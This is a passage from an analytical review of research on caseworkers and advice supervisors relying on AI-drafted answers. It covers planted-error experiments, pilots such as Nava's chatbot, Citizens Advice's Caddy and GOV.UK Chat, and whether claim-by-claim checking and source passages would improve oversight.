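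With the ranked highlights, participants finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. On average, they used 0.13 of their five checks on text without errors, compared with 1.75. They judged 72.5% of the items they checked correctly, compared with 62.5%, but with so few participants this difference could be due to chance.

The measures covered only the items people chose to check, so an error that nobody selected did not count against either display. Several participants recognized the risk of missing errors in unmarked text. One said there was no way they would verify a sentence without a mark, and another admitted to reading the unmarked text less carefully. A third instead spent extra time looking for problems the system had missed. In the savings example, anyone who read only the two flagged claims would miss the home-sale exception.

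In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (November 2026) tested the display most similar to showing a contradicted claim with its evidence. They linked each figure in a chatbot's answer to the calculation behind it, and showed both in red if the calculation contradicted the figure. Ninety people whose jobs involved data analysis rated the accuracy of ten statements about an online shop, four of them wrong, on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

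| Average rating | No explanation | Program code | Calculation with red flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

Without an explanation, people rated the wrong statements slightly higher than the correct ones. With red flags, they easily told the two apart. But the researchers placed the flags, so every error had a flag and no correct statement did. The experiment therefore shows that people notice and believe accurate flags with evidence beside them, but not whether they would catch an error the checker missed or keep a correct claim it flagged. It also measured only opinions about the statements, not decisions or corrections.

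In a companion experiment with 90 other people, all ten statements were correct. Program code raised their ratings almost as much as the clearer calculations did, although 17 of the 30 people in the code group were beginners at coding or had never coded. Some may have believed the statements more because they came with supporting material, whether or not they could follow it. A list of official links could reassure a busy supervisor in the same way.

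People follow wrong verdicts from real systems. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), a study of chatbots that check news headlines, found that wrong verdicts significantly changed what users believed.

### Passages, verdicts or both

In most of these designs, showing people a conclusion helps them when it is right but makes them worse at noticing when it is wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several other studies in which explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI whether or not it was correct.

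Giving people alternatives instead of one conclusion has not fixed this. Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation for each. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI's own answer was right, but the gain of 5.3 points when it was wrong could have been due to chance. People also tended to favour the answer listed first.

Shi and colleagues therefore showed people up to three answers in random order and hid the AI's confidence. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people answered 20.6% correctly with this help and 36.7% without it. Even when the AI's highest-confidence answer was wrong and a correct one was also shown, people rarely chose the correct one. The researchers caution that the comparison does not prove the help caused the difference. The assistant had no search tool, so people saw its answers without any passages to check them against.

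*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, reports a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues in which explanations did not increase over-reliance. Participants could open two evidence passages for each claim, and 64% opened both every time. Some used the passages to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. Access to the passages may explain why the result differs from that of the CSIRO study, where the explanation group had nothing else to read. It doesn't explain the DeepMind result, in which people had the quotes on the same screen and still followed wrong verdicts.

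Passages should therefore be the main part of any display. But with passages alone, a supervisor would not know where to start in a long draft and could lose the time saved on each claim.

The two kinds of verdict also carry different risks. If a supervisor believes a wrong "contradicted" verdict, they may cut a correct sentence from the draft, but the passage beside it gives them a chance to notice the mistake. If they believe a wrong "supported" verdict, the client receives the error. A sensible display might therefore flag doubtful claims and show their passages, while leaving other claims without a tick or colour and keeping their passages one click away. The flag could read "check this against the passage" instead of "this is false", and the display could hide the checker's reasoning until the supervisor has decided. Shi and colleagues also suggest asking for a person's judgement before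 showing the AI's. However, according to *Justified or Just Convincing?*, earlier measures of this type reduced over-reliance without making people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

None of these experiments tested that combination, but a service could test it with its own supervisors. It could plant errors in old drafts at a realistic rate, including errors that its checker misses, and leave in some correct claims that the checker flags. Supervisors would work with passages alone, with passages and flags, or with the usual links, in random order. The service would count the errors they caught in flagged and unflagged text separately, the correct claims they deleted, and the minutes they spent. It should repeat the test a few months later, when the supervisors are used to the display.

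## Trials with caseworkers and benefits staff

Three American studies tested AI tools with caseworkers and benefits staff. In two of them, caseworkers received suggested answers to questions about the rules. In the third, benefits staff received draft questions to send to claimants and employers. None of the tools split an answer into claims or gave verdicts, so the studies did not test claim-by-claim checking. They show how trained people respond to AI text, whether right or wrong, when none of it is flagged.

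### An experiment with planted errors

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) report a randomised experiment on SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. Between May and July 2025, they recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers, who had about four years' experience on average, help people apply for benefits but don't decide claims. They have to cover many programmes, which makes it hard to become an expert in any one.

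Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions with four or five options, and the researchers asked them not to use Google or a chatbot. The topics came from federal records of common mistakes by SNAP agencies. GPT-4 drafted the questions, people with experience as SNAP auditors revised them, and two of these experts confirmed each answer. The questions were deliberately hard. On average, caseworkers said only about half resembled situations they met in their work.

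A control group of 31 people saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggested answer to each one. The text appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were writing it, but the researchers had prepared it in advance. They had OpenAI models produce many answers, then worked with SNAP experts to choose the most helpful correct one for each question and, for 35 questions, the most plausible wrong one. They could set the share of correct suggestions at ten levels between 53% and 100% by choosing which version each person saw. The results should therefore stay relevant longer than those from a test of one chatbot.

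| Suggestions shown | Caseworkers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% correct | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% correct | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% correct | 51 | 76% |

Caseworkers without help got only half the questions right, so even the worst suggestions helped on average. The best suggestions raised accuracy by 27 percentage points. Suggestions saved almost no time, as the median question took about 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without.

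### What a wrong suggestion does

The averages don't show what happened when a suggestion was wrong. The next table covers only the 35 questions that ever came with a wrong suggestion, which were harder than the rest. The labels "easy", "medium" and "hard" are based on how well the control group did on these questions.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
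| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |
| 4 easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| 11 medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| 20 hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

When shown a wrong suggestion, caseworkers did slightly worse overall than random guessing, which would score 20% to 25%. The suggestion drew them towards one particular wrong option. Accuracy fell most on the easy questions, by nearly two thirds. Most caseworkers would have answered those questions correctly without a suggestion.

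Carelessness does not seem to explain the fall in accuracy. The test included a difficult attention check, which 37% of caseworkers failed. Among those who passed, a wrong suggestion on an easy question lowered accuracy from 79% to 24%, an even larger fall. But only four easy questions came with a wrong suggestion. The researchers also used the control group's own results to decide which questions were easy, which tends to overstate that group's accuracy on them, so the true fall may be smaller.

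The table also shows how accurate suggestions have to be before they do more good than harm:

break-even accuracy = (score with none − score with a wrong one) ÷ (score with a correct one − score with a wrong one)

The result is 81% for easy questions and 17% for hard ones, so almost any suggestions help with hard questions. The calculation assumes that the chatbot's overall accuracy doesn't affect how people react to a given suggestion. The data support this, because overall accuracy made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for whether each suggestion was right.

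A supervisor who knows the rules well is probably in a similar position to a caseworker with an easy question. If so, drafts that are right four times out of five would not help the supervisor overall, though they would help a trainee a great deal.

### Why better suggestions stopped helping

Caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. At the end of the test, they estimated what share of the suggestions had been correct, and their estimates had almost no correlation with the true share (0.04). They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not clearly change with the chatbot's quality. The best predictor of agreement was earlier agreement: people who had agreed more often earlier in the test were more likely to agree again. Years of experience made little difference to their scores.

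This helps to explain why the gains levelled off. Caseworkers' scores rose with the chatbot's accuracy at first but began to lag behind once accuracy reached around 80%. In the group with the best suggestions, about 98% of the suggestions were correct, yet caseworkers scored 76%. The gap was widest on hard questions. Caseworkers whose suggestions were all correct got 65% of these right, compared with 22% in the control group, but would have scored 100% by following every suggestion.

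Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust. The name leaves out the heavy over-reliance on wrong suggestions that the same experiment found. Both would occur if people accept a roughly fixed share of suggestions without knowing which are correct. Encouraging them to trust the chatbot more would then lead them to accept more correct suggestions but also more wrong ones. Inattention seems to play little part here either, because caseworkers who passed the attention check scored 77% with the best suggestions, almost the same as the whole group.

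The researchers consider correct suggestions that people don't use a much larger problem than wrong ones they follow, because chatbots are likely to improve and errors to become rare. That is reasonable if the aim is to get as many answers right as possible. But in practice, a caseworker who doubts a correct suggestion can look up the rule or ask a colleague, which the experiment discouraged, while one who believes a wrong suggestion has no reason to check it.

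### When the answer depends on the client

Every question came with a card that described the client's age, gender, citizenship, disability status and employment. These details made no difference to the answer for most questions, but they determined the answer to four questions in each test.

One of the four is about a client who wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A deduction lowers the income that counts, which can raise the benefit. A client aged 60 or over can deduct the cost, but a younger client who is not legally disabled can't deduct any medical expenses. The caseworker has to know the rule and notice the right line on the card.

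| Accuracy | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer depends on the client's details | 33% | 68% | 7% |
| Answer does not depend on them | 51% | 80% | 20% |

Only 7% of answers were right when the suggestion was wrong and the client's details mattered. There were only four such questions, and they may have been harder for other reasons, so the experiment can't show that the details caused the difficulty. But the questions resemble the savings example, where the answer depended on the home sale.

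### The same chatbot on open questions

The experiment used prepared suggestions, but a real chatbot inspired it. Nava, a company that builds technology for public services, had developed the chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles. Gosciak and colleagues put all 89 questions from their study to it, and it answered 85% correctly. When they asked the same questions without the answer options, its accuracy fell to 76%.

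Advisers ask open questions, so the lower figure is the better guide to daily use. However, it describes a chatbot from 2025, and current models would probably do better. In many of the failures, the chatbot focused on a minor point instead of answering the question. Claim checking can miss this kind of failure too.

Unlike the answers from Nava's chatbot, the suggestions in the experiment did not quote the policy documents. The researchers think that word-for-word citations could reduce both kinds of error, because caseworkers could use them to confirm a correct suggestion or find the right answer themselves. They also warn that this takes time and motivation, which caseworkers may not have. They have announced a follow-up study on whether citations improve accuracy but do not appear to have published any results yet. The study would be the closest test so far of showing advice workers the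 source passage beside the answer, which is one part of claim checking.

### Nava's pilot with quotations

Nava has tested its chatbot, including the quotations, in real casework. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*. Several of these researchers also worked on the randomised experiment, and about a third of the caseworkers in that experiment had taken part in the pilot.

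After writing its answer, the model lists the documents and paragraph numbers it used. Ordinary software then copies those paragraphs from the source and shows them as quotations below the answer, with links. As Nava PBC's *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot* explains, the model never writes the quotations itself, which guards against invented ones. The model can still misread the paragraphs it cites, so caseworkers have to check the answer against them.

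About 65% of the caseworkers with access used the chatbot, and they sent an average of 14 questions each, or one a week. Use declined over time. It was higher at organisations that took an active part in training and kept encouraging staff to use the chatbot, and at those that see many new clients quickly rather than supporting the same people long term. Some caseworkers ran benefit checks only once or twice a month and forgot the chatbot existed, according to Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025).

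Opinions of the chatbot were mixed. In the pilot, 40% of people would strongly recommend it. Its Net Promoter Score, which is that share minus the share who gave low ratings, was 11 on a scale from −100 to 100, which implies that about 29% gave low ratings. The pilot also compared caseworkers with and without the chatbot to see whether it made learning the rules easier or the work less stressful. The results were promising but inconclusive, because the groups were small and many people did not complete the final survey.

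Chen and colleagues at Nava also estimate that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%. This figure appears to come from the randomised experiment, not the pilot, so it is not good evidence that caseworkers in the pilot gave better advice. It also seems to be a relative gain, since suggestions raised the average score in the experiment from 49% to 70%, an increase of 21 points, or about 44%.

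Caseworkers liked seeing the sources. One said the chatbot "gives you the source of where you're getting the info from", and another trusted it more than Google, which might return information from 2020. Some used it to double-check steps and required documents before recommending anything to a client. Others worried about outdated rules and wanted a "last updated" date on every answer, or preferred to go straight to the official website.

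These comments show that quotations can make people trust a chatbot more, but not that people check its answers against them. A caseworker quoted on Nava PBC's *Assistive Chatbot* product page valued the tool because she no longer had to leave it to search for answers. That saves time, but it could mean she checks less. Workers are also unlikely to compare answers with quotations carefully under the pressure of live calls. "We only have two minutes at a time to put people on hold," one benefits worker told Nava PBC, adding that shorter answers were better.

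### Colorado's trial of drafted questions

The third study had both a control group and experts who judged the results without knowing who had written them. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's unemployment benefits department. Its adjudicators, the officials who decide claims, often need more facts about why somebody left a job. If a claimant mentions unsafe staffing levels, for example, the adjudicator has to find out whether the problem was serious enough to qualify. The AI tool suggested topics to follow up and drafted questions for the claimant or the employer.

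This is further from claim checking than a suggested answer is, because a question can't be true or false. It is closer to the follow-up questions suggested earlier as a way to get missing facts.

Eight adjudicators worked on 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs. They alternated between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, and which came first was random. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without, and the trial produced 788 drafts. Six reviewers from the department's quality assurance team and senior management then made 1,598 pairwise comparisons of drafts for the same claim.

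The adjudicators liked the tool. All eight called it very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly. The other measures were less favourable:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average drafting time | 4 seconds shorter with the tool, which could easily be chance |
| Average number of questions | 4.3 with the tool, 3.8 without |
| Claims that needed follow-up, according to the adjudicators | 87% with and without the tool |
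| Reviewers' preference, 750 comparisons | No clear difference |

The tool sped up some simple claims. On complex ones, adjudicators spent about as much time editing the draft as they saved by not writing it. They were generally enthusiastic about the tool, but only half thought it saved time, which is closer to the measured result.

A comparison with past practice would have led to a different conclusion. The reviewers also compared drafts the tool wrote alone with the questions the department originally sent, and preferred the tool's drafts in 54% of 90 comparisons and the original questions in 31%. Magesh and colleagues describe this as a significant improvement, although by their own test a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. In a separate comparison, the reviewers preferred the questions adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the original ones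 by 56% to 26%, a much clearer result.

The adjudicators therefore improved on past work without any AI help. The researchers offer three possible reasons: the department may have chosen unusually capable staff, the trial had no backlog and a clearer screen, or people took more care because they knew someone was studying their work. A service that introduced a claim checker and compared its drafts with last year's could easily mistake the same kind of improvement for an effect of the checker. Such a service needs a control group that works under the same conditions at the same time.

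The tool may have helped some people more than others. Two adjudicators said it often found topics they would have missed. They asked roughly one more question per claim with the tool, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts the two wrote with it to those they wrote alone. Their drafts were weaker than their colleagues' without the tool, but about as good with it. Magesh and colleagues suggest that such tools could make decisions more consistent and help less experienced staff. But the finding is based on two people, and the researchers grouped them by their opinion of the tool, not by their experience.

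The adjudicators usually edited the tool's draft. They used it unchanged 22% of the time and discarded it almost entirely 1% of the time. The reviewers preferred the edited drafts to the unedited ones. The researchers found no evidence of over-reliance or under-reliance on the tool.

The two studies measured different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the SNAP experiment. Adjudicators in the Colorado trial improved ordinary drafts, but nobody planted errors in them, so the trial did not test whether adjudicators would catch a plausible false statement. The task may also have encouraged more thought, because adjudicators chose the topics before the tool wrote anything and edited a list of questions instead of accepting or rejecting one answer. The model was small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters, because the department required all claimants' data to stay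 on systems it controlled. A stronger model might save more editing, but a charity that keeps its clients' data on its own premises would face the same limit on model size.

### Where claim checking could change these results

What follows is inference, since none of the three studies included a checker.

A checker is most useful when a caseworker knows the right answer but abandons it after seeing a wrong suggestion. A flag could be enough to make them return to their own answer. On a hard question, a flag alone would help much less, because a caseworker who rejects the wrong suggestion still doesn't know the right answer.

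The SNAP results allow a rough estimate for a hypothetical checker that flags 80% of wrong suggestions and 40% of correct ones, if caseworkers ignore any flagged suggestion and then do as well as the control group. The 40% is the rate calculated earlier for a correct draft of ten claims with a 5% false-alarm rate per claim.

| Accuracy | Without a checker | With a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question, wrong suggestion | 30% | 66% |
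| Hard question, wrong suggestion | 13% | 21% |
| Easy question, correct suggestion | 85% | 81% |
| Hard question, correct suggestion | 68% | 50% |

This checker would do more good than harm only if fewer than about 90% of suggestions were correct on easy questions, and fewer than about 29% on hard ones. With good drafts, it would lower accuracy on both. These assumptions are pessimistic, because a short suggestion would get fewer false flags, and a sensible caseworker would not reject a whole answer over one doubtful claim. But the effect depends heavily on what people do after they see a flag. They may learn the right answer or see that the flag is false if they read the passage, but if they just drop the suggestion, false flags will add to the under-reliance that Gosciak and colleagues found.

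Passages could also help people accept correct suggestions they would otherwise ignore. A caseworker who doubts an unfamiliar rule has a good reason to accept it after reading the same rule in the policy manual. But anything that makes people more willing to accept suggestions may also lead them to accept wrong ones, as explanations and coloured text did in the experiments with general raters.

Caseworkers may also lack the time to read the passages. In the Australian experiment, people took 33 seconds on average to judge one answer correctly from three paragraphs. At that speed, a caseworker with a client on hold for two minutes could check three claims. A supervisor reviewing a draft away from the client has somewhat more time, but not enough to read the evidence for 18 claims. Use also fell during Nava's pilot, which suggests that initial interest does not reliably predict what people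 will still do after three months.

Claim checking would probably help least with questions like the one about medical transport. Suppose a caseworker reads a suggestion that a 40-year-old client without a disability can deduct travel to medical appointments. If the claim omits the client's age and disability status, a passage about older clients could lead the checker to mark it as supported. The caseworker would then see a wrong suggestion with no flag, a situation in which only 7% of answers were right.

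## What live advice services do and report

Public descriptions of Caddy, the Citizens Advice assistant, mention links to sources but no automatic check of individual claims, so its results show how supervisors handle drafts that haven't been checked this way. According to SCVO, Citizens Advice has worked on a larger version since 2024 with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a UK government team that builds AI tools for public services.

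### How supervisors review Caddy's drafts

In the pilot that Citizens Advice presented in March 2025, Caddy searched only two websites, GOV.UK and the charity's knowledge base. The supervisor saw the draft answer with a box for edits, a thumbs-up button to approve it and a thumbs-down button to reject it. Supervisors in the six pilot offices approved 80% of drafts, according to Stanford Law School.

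One cause was the short list of sources, which did not always cover specialised benefit or debt questions. A claim checker that searched the same two sites could flag a sentence the model had added from its training data, but it could not supply a rule missing from both sites. Citizens Advice was considering adding more sources.

The other cause was vague or incomplete questions. If an adviser asks whether a client can get help with rent but doesn't give the client's age or landlord, the draft may accurately describe the wrong benefit, and a claim checker would pass it. Citizens Advice planned to train advisers to write better questions and to have Caddy ask follow-up questions, which would address this problem more directly than claim checking.

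### Why 80% approval is not 80% accuracy

Stanford Law School treats the 80% as an accuracy rate, but i.AI's page *Caddy* describes it as the share of drafts good enough to go to advisers without revision. On that definition, if a supervisor added a local phone number to a correct draft, that draft would fall into the other 20%. The 80% may also include drafts with errors that supervisors missed.

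If c is the share of drafts that are correct, a the share of correct drafts that supervisors approve, and b the share of wrong drafts that they approve, then

share approved = c × a + (1 − c) × b

Very different services can have the same approval rate, as two invented examples show.

| | Drafts that are correct | Correct drafts approved | Wrong drafts approved | All drafts approved | Approved drafts that are wrong |
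|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First service | 90% | 85% | 35% | 80% | 4% |
| Second service | 70% | 95% | 45% | 80% | 17% |

The second service gives its advisers about four times as many wrong answers, but nobody could tell this from the approval rate. The rate would also rise if supervisors became tired and read less carefully. The share of wrong drafts that supervisors approve is unlikely to be close to zero, since caseworkers in the SNAP experiment followed many wrong suggestions on questions they could have answered without help.

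*i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) lists a supervisor's check as one way to measure the quality of a tool's output. A service could separate the three quantities by asking a second expert to judge a random sample of approved and rejected drafts. That expert would need to see the facts of the case but not the first supervisor's decision.

i.AI's more recent page *Building better frontline services* gives Caddy a "90% approval rating from advisers". This appears to measure what advisers think of the tool, so it does not show that supervisors now approve 90% of drafts instead of 80%.

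### What the Caddy trial measured

Public accounts of Caddy describe its time savings in three ways. Stanford Law School reports that response times fell from ten minutes to four, a 60% drop that it gives as 50%. A Sky News story carried by More Radio reports that the average phone call fell from eight minutes to four. *Building better frontline services* reports that Caddy halved the time taken to respond to questions in a randomised trial. None of these figures measures how long a supervisor spends on each draft, which is what a service short of supervisors most needs to know and what a claim checker would have to reduce.

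UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* adds that the results came from over 1,000 calls. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as a control group to say they were confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem. The *Caddy* page presents the second result as problems resolved, but advisers reported only that they could resolve them. An adviser can feel confident about a wrong answer, especially after a supervisor has approved it.

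i.AI does not appear to have published a full report of the trial. Its 2025 article on evaluation links to a full report for Consult, a tool that analyses responses to public consultations, but offers only "some details" for Caddy. Outsiders therefore can't check what help the control group had, how the trial assigned advisers or calls, or whether anyone looked for errors in approved drafts. *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions*, the government's own advice, tells evaluators to be clear about risks and unintended consequences, and wrong answers that gain a supervisor's approval are an obvious one here.

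Caddy also appears to have no public transparency record. Central government bodies must publish these records for algorithmic tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people. The rule may not cover Caddy, because a charity's advisers use it and it does not make decisions.

i.AI has been more open about Medguard, a research project on AI checks of patients' prescriptions. Experts reviewed 277 cases. The system found every known prescribing problem but raised false alarms for 17% of patients, and it identified all the relevant issues and recommended the right action in only 46.9% of cases. Its main weakness was reasoning about the individual patient rather than medical knowledge. The same kind of review for Caddy would replace the approval rate with a measure of how often its drafts are right for the client.

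### From every draft to "when needed"

During the pilot, Citizens Advice required a supervisor to review every AI response. i.AI kept that rule when it first extended Caddy, according to UKAuthority. By September 2026, *Building better frontline services* described Caddy as sending responses for human checks "when needed". More than 40 local offices were using it by then, over 70 more were on a waiting list, and i.AI hoped to reach all 250 in England and Wales.

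i.AI does not appear to have explained who or what decides that a check is needed. The phrase could be a loose description of the old rule, but plans from early 2025 suggest a real change. Citizens Advice was then exploring whether experienced advisers could approve drafts themselves in low-risk cases. It also wanted to build a bank of "100% accurate" answers that advisers could use without review, and that might later support a chatbot for clients.

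### GOV.UK Chat, which has no supervisor

GOV.UK Chat answers the public directly, and the Government Digital Service opened it to all users of the GOV.UK app in May 2026. Horton (2026), in *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*, reports that more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions since a quiet launch in March, mostly about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. The team planned to start testing it on the GOV.UK website later in the year, but does not appear to have published results from those tests or newer accuracy figures.

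*Developing GOV.UK Chat* sets out six criteria for judging the system. A claim-by-claim checker could test only some of them.

| Criterion | What the team looks for | Could a claim checker test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer strictly follows the GOV.UK content that the search returned | Yes |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact agrees with GOV.UK sources | Yes |
| Factual completeness | The answer includes all necessary details | No |
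| Relevance and answer rate | The answer addresses the question, and the system handles out-of-scope questions correctly | No |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent | Only by comparing repeated answers |
| Reputational safety | Little risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content | Partly |

Groundedness and factual accuracy can come apart when the search returns the wrong page.

The team checks answers at three stages. During development, language models act as judges and score test answers, and subject experts and content designers review samples by hand. The tool's transparency record, Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, lists "factual precision" and "factual recall" among the judges' measures. It gives no formulas, but the terms usually mean

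precision = correct facts in the answer ÷ all facts in the answer

recall = facts from an ideal answer that the answer contains ÷ all facts in the ideal answer

Precision is close to the fraction that FActScore calculates. Recall accounts for omissions, which the team can detect because it has an ideal answer for each test question. A government service may therefore already be scoring answers fact by fact, but only to improve the system.

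Another model pass checks each answer's language, tone and quality, and whether it gives advice, and only answers that pass reach the user. The public descriptions don't mention checking each statement against its source at this stage. Once the system is live, automatic monitoring flags possible quality and safety problems for staff to review later.

The "human review" section of the transparency record says that users can see which pages an answer came from and should check them. This gives the supervisor's job to a member of the public, who may not know that a rule has an exception.

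### What the 90% accuracy figure covers

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90% because of the team's work and better underlying models. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Experts and automated tools apply these standards, and they are more independent than a supervisor with a queue of work, so the 90% can't be compared with Caddy's 80%.

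The remaining 10% of answers, which are inaccurate, often answer only part of the question. That is less alarming than if they all made false statements, but a claim checker would do little about these omissions.

The system also answers only 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to those answers, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). Declining to answer is often safer than giving a wrong answer. The team reduced the number of unanswered questions by having the system ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. Citizens Advice planned similar follow-up questions for Caddy.

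A high average can also hide errors on particular rules. Horton describes a report in *The Times* in which the tax expert Dan Neidle criticised misleading answers on tax, including on the income limits for tax-free childcare and the rules on capital gains tax. A few examples can't show how common such errors are, but a claim checker might catch errors in thresholds and conditions like these if it had the right page.

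User opinion is weaker evidence. In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the tool useful and 64% were satisfied. The study analysed 45 responses, and the percentages match 33 and 29 people.

An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average, and people were more satisfied when the team simulated faster answers. Showing the first sentences while the model writes the rest would help, but the team would have to redesign its safety checks, some of which need the finished text. A claim checker would need it too, since a later sentence may contain the condition that makes an earlier one correct. Supervised services have more time for checks, because another ten seconds would add little to Caddy's four-minute cycle.

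### Other services

A three-month experiment at the Department for Education had a similar structure to Caddy's. Regional officers send questions about policy guidance to a central team of experts, who tried an assistant that linked its answers to specific sections of that guidance. *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026), by dxw, the digital agency that worked on the experiment, describes supervised sessions on past questions, then two weeks in which the experts used an improved version on new questions and kept diaries.

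The assistant helped experts find the relevant passage, but it could not answer questions that depended on local knowledge. It also seemed less useful when the documents covered many parts of a complex field, so a service that covers benefits, housing and debt together may have the same problem. dxw concludes that users must be able to recognise an inaccurate answer, but gives no figures for how often the experts did so.

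The debt charity Money Advice Trust has used AI to write letters confirming the advice a client received. Joseph says in *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* that the charity still wants to test the effect on clients. A checker for such letters would have to compare them with both the record of the advice and the rules.

The Centre for Homelessness Impact is running a randomised trial of a housing-advice chatbot that uses guidance from Shelter, Citizens Advice and the government. The trial measures whether the chatbot reduces the number of people to whom councils owe a legal homelessness duty. That outcome matters more than whether a supervisor liked a draft answer, but it can't show which answers were wrong or why.

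Many more tools are on their way. KBY Technologies' *58% of the UK Government's New AI Tools Use Large Language Models* counted 161 public transparency records in December 2026, of which 58 were for tools that use language models or other generative AI. Nineteen of those tools were in full production. The newer ones include the DWP's Ask, which is in public testing, and its Work Hub, which is in production. In *Department for Work and Pensions*, an answer to Parliament, the minister Western (2025) said the department makes sure the outputs of its generative AI tools can be traced back.

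None of these services is known to show staff a verdict on each claim. No other public body is known to do so either, though one may exist, particularly outside Britain. The closest known examples are Nava's chatbot, which shows caseworkers the quoted source paragraphs, and GOV.UK Chat's factual scores, which only its developers use.

A service could try claim checking before the supervisor sees a draft, on the supervisor's screen, in a rule for deciding which drafts skip review, or in later audits.

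### Correcting drafts before review

A checker could run as soon as the model finishes a draft and send any unsupported claims back to the model. In the earlier illustration of 100 drafts, it would catch 24 of the 30 wrong claims. If the model corrected all 24, the number of drafts with an error would fall from about 26 to about six, and the supervisor would have no flags to read.

The checker would also send back 48 correct claims, and the model might delete or weaken some of them before anyone saw them. AtomCite's repairs lost about 8% of the correct claims. The supervisor would also receive a draft with fewer errors, but most of those left would be ones the checker can't detect. A service could reduce the risk to correct claims by marking every automatic change and keeping the original wording one click away.

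GOV.UK Chat uses a model to check every answer before anyone reads it, which shows that such checks are practical in a live service. The check blocks unsuitable answers but is not known to correct individual claims, so it is not evidence that checking makes advice more accurate.

### Flags on the supervisor's screen

Flags show a supervisor where to start reading, and they could also improve the service's records. A thumbs-down in Caddy applies to the whole draft, so someone has to study the supervisor's edits to find out what was wrong. If supervisors confirmed or dismissed each flag, the service would learn its false-alarm rate and could see which topics cause problems. To learn about missed errors, it would also need supervisors to judge a sample of unflagged claims.

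The main risk is that supervisors read unflagged text less carefully. The closest evidence comes from the Google DeepMind experiment, whose participants were not advice supervisors, and Nava's pilot, which showed caseworkers quotations but no verdicts.

Writing for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil rights organisation, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban describe a range of human oversight, from simple yes-or-no approval to more interactive work with the system. They argue that people need relevant information when they can act on it, which supports showing the source passage beside the claim.

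They also want overseers to have the power to change, suspend or end the use of a system. For a service like Caddy, this could mean letting supervisors stop it from answering eviction questions on the day the law changes. Without that power, supervisors would have to reject the same wrong sentence in draft after draft.

### Letting some drafts skip review

Services would save the most by using the checker to decide which drafts need a supervisor. At the rates in the same illustration, a service with 1,000 drafts a week could save its supervisors about 470 reviews, but about 28 drafts with a wrong claim would reach advisers without a supervisor reading them. Drafts that left out a condition would add to that number.

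The nearest test is again the DeepMind study, in which routing let slightly more than half of the AI's errors through unread.

Letting experienced advisers approve drafts themselves is a different proposal, because a person would still read every draft. Advisers in the Caddy pilot asked for this, and it would remove the wait for a supervisor and leave supervisors more time for trainees. The adviser also knows the client. If a draft says that someone with £17,500 can't get Universal Credit, an adviser who remembers that the money came from a house sale can question it. A supervisor would know about the sale only if the adviser had typed it in.

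But the service would lose a second opinion. An adviser who did not think to ask where the money came from is unlikely to notice the gap in the answer. Experience alone may not solve this, since years in the job made little difference to caseworkers' scores in the SNAP experiment. Those caseworkers covered many programmes, though, and specialist advisers might do better. A service could test this by letting experienced advisers approve drafts while a supervisor reviewed a random share of them without seeing the advisers' decisions.

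Much then depends on what counts as low risk, and the question itself may not reveal this. At CPAG's 2026 webinar *Understanding the impact of AI in the advice sector*, Baljit Badesha of Nucleus Legal Advice described clients who had researched debt relief orders online and already decided to get one. A debt relief order is a legal way for people with little money to have debts written off. His advisers have to revisit that decision with these clients, because the effect on their housing depends on the tenancy, the landlord and the council's policy, and some could become homeless. A draft on who qualifies for an order would look routine and might contain only supported claims, yet not mention the risk to the client's housing.

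A safer rule would therefore depend on the consequences of a wrong answer as well as the checker's verdicts. Drafts about repayments, deadlines, losing a home or giving up a benefit could always go to a supervisor. Immigration drafts would have to go to a supervisor, because the accreditation for that work depends on it. Drafts about where to find a form could go straight to the adviser.

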